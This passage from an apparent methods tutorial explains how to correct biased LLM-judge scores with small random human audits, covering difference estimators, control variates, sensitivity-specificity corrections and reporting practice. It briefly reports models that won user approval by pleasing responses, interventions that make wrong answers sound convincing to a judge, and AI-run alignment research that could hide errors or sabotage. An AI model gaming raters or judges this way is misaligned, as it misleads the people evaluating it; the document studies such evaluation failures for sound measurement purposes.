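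Using a different judge for the final test helps when the two judges make different mistakes. In the example with 100 candidates, the winner scored 4.2, of which 1.5 was quality and 2.7 was error. A second judge with unrelated errors would give it an average score of 1.5, its true quality. If the second judge's errors were just as large but had a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's, the average would be about 2.8, removing only about half of the exaggeration.

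Researchers rarely know how far two judges' errors overlap, because measuring the overlap requires human ratings or some other independent standard. Separately built classifiers can have related weaknesses. In one case, selecting outputs with one toxicity classifier also lowered another's agreement with people. In the Petri audits by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios and judged the replies, and the agents that designed the methods were also Claude models. Using a judge from another company and scenarios from a third source would have been a stricter test.

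New human ratings can catch errors that all the automatic judges share, if researchers collect them after optimization ends and for both the original and the optimized model. Chawla and colleagues' ratings of 100 examples were enough to cast doubt on the gains in automatic scores, but too few to rule out a small improvement or a small loss.

Human ratings can become a target too. The GPT-4o update and the experimental version of Llama 4 both did well with users partly because they liked how the models responded, so asking more users the same question would probably have repeated the error. If researchers change an intervention in response to human ratings, they need new outputs and preferably new raters for the next test.

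*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research done by AI agents could look convincing but contain serious systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage the work. The risk is greatest for tasks with no clear way to check the answer. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing failures that public benchmarks already measure, so their success doesn't show that the same checks would be enough for less well-defined problems.

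## Combining cheap scores with a small number of human ratings

Researchers can correct automatic scores by having people rate only some of the outputs. They score every output automatically, have people rate a random sample (an audit), and use the audit to estimate how far the average automatic score is from the average human rating.

### The difference estimator

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 outputs an average fluency rating of 1.60 out of 2. People rate 100 randomly chosen outputs, and their ratings are on average 0.15 points lower than the judge's ratings of the same texts. The corrected average is 1.60 − 0.15, or 1.45. In general:

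Estimate = average metric score over all outputs + average of (human rating − metric score) over audited outputs

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses it as the simplest case of a family of methods that combine a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions.

The correction removes the metric's average bias whatever its cause, whether the judge scores all outputs too high or only long ones. Over all 10,000 outputs, the average gap is the human average minus the metric average, so adding the gap to the metric average gives exactly the human average. A random audit estimates that gap without systematic error. The correction doesn't fix the individual scores, so it can't identify which outputs are bad.

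With n audited outputs out of a much larger number N, an approximate 95% interval is:

Estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the gap / n + variance of the metric / N)

The second term nearly disappears when N is in the thousands, so precision depends on how much the gap varies from one output to the next. A judge that always scores 0.15 points too high needs hardly any auditing, while one that is right on average but often a whole point off in either direction needs a lot.

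### How much rating effort a metric saves

The plain difference estimator can be less precise than ignoring the metric. If the metric and the human ratings have the same spread but correlate at only 0.19, the gap between them has 1.62 times the variance of the human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives the metric an adjustable weight w:

Estimate = human average in the audit + w × (metric average over all outputs − metric average in the audit)

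A weight of 0 leaves out the metric, and a weight of 1 gives the difference estimator. If the audited outputs happened to get higher metric scores than the rest, they are probably better, so the formula lowers the average human rating to compensate. The better the metric predicts human ratings, the larger this adjustment should be.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had already applied this idea to generated text in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), where they called it control variates. The term comes from computer simulation, where a quantity with a known average can reduce the noise in an estimate of a related quantity. They proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric can guarantee a lower variance.

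The combined estimate has 1 − r² times the variance of an estimate from human ratings alone, where r is the item-level Pearson correlation between metric and rating. This assumes that the metric scores get the weight that minimizes variance and that there are many more scored outputs than rated ones.

| Item-level correlation | Number of ordinary ratings that 100 ratings plus the metric are worth |
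|---|---|
| 0.19 | 104 |
| 0.55 | 143 |
| 0.90 | 526 |

The first two values are roughly the correlations that Xenos and colleagues found for their judge's ratings of fluency and of the target concept. They reported Spearman correlations, so the savings are approximate. Their judge ranked all five steering methods in the same order as people did, yet its fluency ratings would save researchers only about 4% of their rating effort. The formula doesn't include method-level agreement, so a metric can rank methods well and still save almost no human ratings. Halving the number of ratings requires a correlation of about 0.71.

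Chaganty and colleagues saw the same thing in practice. On a question-answering task, ROUGE-L agreed well with human ratings when both were averaged for each system, but for single answers from one system the correlation was 0.31. Across question answering and summarization, the metrics reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%. In machine translation, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that ranking metrics by how many human ratings they save gives a very different order from ranking them by how well they compare systems.

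Disagreement among raters also limits how many ratings a metric can save, because a metric can account for real differences between outputs but not for a rater's random errors. Chaganty and colleagues found that these two sources of variation were equally large for the overall quality of summaries, so even a perfect metric would only halve the number of ratings needed.

Researchers reduced rater noise by asking people to edit each summary until it was good and measuring how much they changed it. The ratio of rater noise to real differences between summaries fell from 1.00 to 0.36. But an edit cost about $0.40 and a rating $0.15, so editing would cost more than rating for the same relative precision unless the automatic metric were nearly perfect.

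### A worked before-and-after comparison

Suppose a judge reports that an intervention raised a model's success rate from 60% to 80%. Researchers audit 100 random outputs from each side.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate according to the judge | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Judge's overstatement in the audit | 5 points | 20 points | |
| Corrected success rate | 55% | 60% | +5 points |

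Three quarters of the apparent gain came from the judge giving higher scores to answers of the same quality. This could happen if the intervention made wrong answers sound more convincing.

The corrected gain is also uncertain. If the gap between judge and rater has a standard deviation of 0.45 on each side, the standard error of the gain is √(0.45²/100 + 0.45²/100), or about 6.4 points. Sampling error in the judge's averages raises this to about 6.7 points if the judge scored 1,000 outputs on each side. Even without that extra error, the 95% interval runs from roughly −7 to 17 points. This excludes a gain of 20 points but includes zero, so we can't tell from the audit whether the intervention helped at all.

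The judge adds little precision here, since comparing the two sets of 100 human ratings directly would give a standard error of about 7.0 points. The audit is therefore useful mainly for preventing a false claim.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) provides formulas that researchers can use before they start to estimate how many audits they need. The study in the example would need about 1,270 audits on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level.

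Auditing both models' answers to the same prompts usually makes the comparison more precise, because some prompts are hard for both models or confuse the judge on both answers. If the two gaps for a prompt correlate at 0.5, the standard error in the example falls from 6.4 to 4.5 points. In six translation datasets, Gao and colleagues found that using different inputs for the two systems increased the variance by between 11% and 167% on average, even when a metric was used. How much a metric reduces the number of human ratings needed in a paired comparison depends on how closely the *change* in its score follows the change in the human rating on the same prompt. How well it rates single outputs is not a reliable guide to this.

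Applying the same correction to both results would hide the problem completely. If the researchers audited only the original model and subtracted 5 points from both results, they would get 55% and 75%. If they pooled the two audits and subtracted the average overstatement of 12.5 points, they would get 47.5% and 67.5%. The gain is 20 points either way, because subtracting the same number from both results doesn't change the difference between them.

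### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers can instead estimate the judge's two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it accepts, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. If the true success rate is θ, the judge's expected success rate is:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

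θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. They consider a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overstates success rates below 75% and understates those above. It reports a true rate of 50% as 60%, and a true rate of 25% as 45%. The overstatement doubles from 10 to 20 points although the judge's error rates are the same, so researchers could use the sensitivity and specificity from one case to correct the other, but could not simply subtract the same number of points.

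An intervention can change the two rates, so measuring them once and reusing them for every new model can give a wrong correction. In the before-and-after example, the audit results imply that the judge accepted about 86% of good outputs and 28% of bad ones before the intervention, and 55% of bad ones after it. Applying the original rates to the new model gives a corrected success rate of 90% and a gain of 35 points. The audited gain was 5 points, so the corrected gain is further off than the raw gain of 20 points.

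The error grows because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any difference between the assumed and actual rates.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with Mistral Large as the judge. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

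| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | – |
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Weighted difference estimator, separate for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates gave the wrong model a lead with high confidence, and that lead was larger than in the raw judge scores. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. The weighted difference estimator ranked the models correctly but overestimated the better model's lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

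Fiedler recommends comparing J between models before sharing a correction. Too large a difference is a clear sign that the models shouldn't share one, but sharing can also mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9 points.

If researchers have to audit each model anyway, the difference estimator is usually the better choice. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples it has a lower variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction. When the ratings are yes-or-no and the estimator uses the best weight, it is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

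The sensitivity and specificity correction can give a less precise estimate than human ratings alone. Lee and colleagues derive a formula under which a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time to improve on human ratings alone. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini met the threshold on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

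### Auditing doubtful outputs more often

A random audit uses most of its human ratings on outputs that the judge probably scored correctly. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) describes how to audit outputs with doubtful scores more often without biasing the result. Each output gets a known probability of being audited, and researchers divide the gap between its human rating and the judge's score by that probability.

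Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs look doubtful, for example because the judge's verdict changes on a second run. Researchers audit 50 of these and 50 of the other 900, and find that the judge overstates success by 40 points on the doubtful outputs and 5 points on the rest.

An unweighted average of the 100 audited gaps would put the overstatement at 22.5 points, which is far too high because doubtful outputs make up half of the audit but only a tenth of all outputs. Weighting corrects this by counting each doubtful output 2 times and each of the others 18 times. The weighted average is (50 × 40 × 2 + 50 × 5 × 18) / 1,000, or 8.5 points, which matches the average over all the outputs.

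*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) explains that the best probability of auditing an output is proportional to the typical size of the metric's error on similar outputs. Researchers don't know those errors in advance, so they use a substitute such as the judge's stated confidence. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that a poor substitute can produce noisy estimates and wide intervals. If an output with a 1% chance of being audited is selected, the gap between its human rating and its metric score counts 100 times. One confident mistake among 1,000 outputs could then move the estimated success rate by 10 percentage points. Giving every output a reasonable minimum chance of being audited limits this risk.

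Researchers also need to choose the sampling plan before they see the ratings, or use a method that allows the plan to change. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work in this area assumes a fixed plan. An audit that stops as soon as the result looks good violates that assumption.

### Small audits and what to report

The usual intervals can be too narrow when the audit is small. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the standard test produced false positives more often than its stated 5% when there were few human ratings. They suggest a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the paired differences at random to show how large a result chance alone would produce. This test is less likely to detect real differences, and it assumes the paired differences are symmetric around their average. Using the same few ratings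 to choose the metric's weight and compute the interval can also make the interval too narrow, and their method doesn't address this problem.

Even so, a corrected interval from a modest audit is much more trustworthy than an uncorrected one. In the same study, 95% intervals based only on the scores of an LLM judge called GEMBA were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

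*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests such corrections for small evaluations on five collections of real human and judge ratings. Each test uses a random 5% to 40% of the human ratings, and never fewer than 15. Where a collection includes several judges, the tests assign a different judge to each group being compared, which is a good imitation of an intervention that changes the judge's errors.

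Recent guidance agrees that a raw judge score is not enough. Fiedler asks researchers to report:

- whether they corrected the result, and how
- how many human labels they used, and whether the models shared them
- confidence intervals, and which sources of error these include
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J

If J is low or differs greatly between models, he advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the correction that gives the most favorable answer. Sensitivity and specificity don't directly apply to ratings on a scale, but the average gap before and after the intervention, with an interval for each, would serve a similar purpose.

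### What the correction assumes

The audited outputs must be a random sample of the outputs whose scores are averaged, or a weighted sample with known probabilities. If researchers audit whatever looks strange, or skip long, tedious outputs, the gap they measure applies to a different set of outputs. Likewise, an audit of only English answers can't correct a score that also covers Korean ones.

The raters must be able to assess the quality in question, because the method treats their ratings as the truth. Suppose an automatic judge correctly finds factual errors in 20% of outputs, but hurried raters notice them in only 4%. The difference estimator would change the judge's accurate figure to 4%, and a larger audit would make that estimate more precise without removing the error.

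Each new kind of intervention also needs a fresh audit, as does the winner of any search that used the judge's scores, because a correction measured earlier may not fit the new outputs.
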